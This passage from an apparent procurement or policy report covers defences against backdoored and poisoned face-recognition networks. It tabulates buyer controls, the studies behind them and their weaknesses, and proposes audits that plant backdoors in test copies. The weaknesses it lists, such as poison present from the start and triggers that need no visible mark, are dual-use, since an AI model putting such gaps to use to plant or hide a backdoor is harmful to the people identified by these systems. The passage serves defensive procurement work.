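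In the United States, NIST's voluntary 2025 guidance on adversarial machine learning describes data poisoning, backdoors and tampered models, along with possible defences. A supplier can follow it without showing that a particular network is free of backdoors, so a buyer has to put specific demands in the contract.

### What a buyer can demand

| Control | What it could stop | Evidence | Main weakness |
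|---|---|---|---|
| Check the hash of every training image | Pictures swapped after publication | Carlini and colleagues found that their attack depends on users skipping this check | Poison that was present from the start |
| Remove near-duplicates and have people review merges | Repeated copies of one poisoned picture | Dias and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, but did not test poison | Varied photographs with a shared trigger |
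| Use several labellers per image | One dishonest labeller | Wang and colleagues measured how many wrong faces volunteers accept | Cost |
| Train from scratch on checked data | Edited weights and altered losses | Follows from how these attacks work | Poison that the data check missed |
| Compare results with an unrelated network | A backdoor in only one network | Unnervik's team caught 51–63% of large triggers at 1% false alarms | Missed attacks and the cost of a second network |
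| Set the threshold using look-alike strangers | Some impersonation | In tests by Zehavi and colleagues, success fell from 90% to 68% on the CASIA-WebFace network | More rejected users, no help against hidden people |
| Supervise enrolment and remove hats, glasses and patches | An accomplice who enrols with a visible trigger | Follows from how the open-set attacks work | Backdoors that need no visible trigger |

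The first four controls depend on the supplier, so a buyer should ask for records that an outside auditor can check, such as the list of datasets with their hashes, the origin of any downloaded weights and the training code. The auditor could then repeat part of the training and compare the results. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can still run a second network, choose the threshold and supervise enrolment.

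Few airports or banks could retrain a network themselves, so using a second network from another supplier is more realistic. The second network would probably still distinguish two people who were merged in the first, although nobody has tested the Idiap comparison method on Zehavi's edits.

A buyer could also test the supplier's defences by having an independent laboratory plant backdoors in some copies of the network, mix these with clean copies and ask the supplier to identify the backdoored ones. Without the clean copies, a supplier could get a perfect score by flagging every network. The test would measure detection only for the kinds of backdoor that the laboratory planted, but it would be better evidence than a general promise to screen the data.

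A test result applies only to the version that the laboratory tested, and a supplier's later update can introduce a backdoor. The contract should require the supplier to provide the hash of the tested network. The operator should check the hash on every device before installation and repeat the tests whenever the hash changes.
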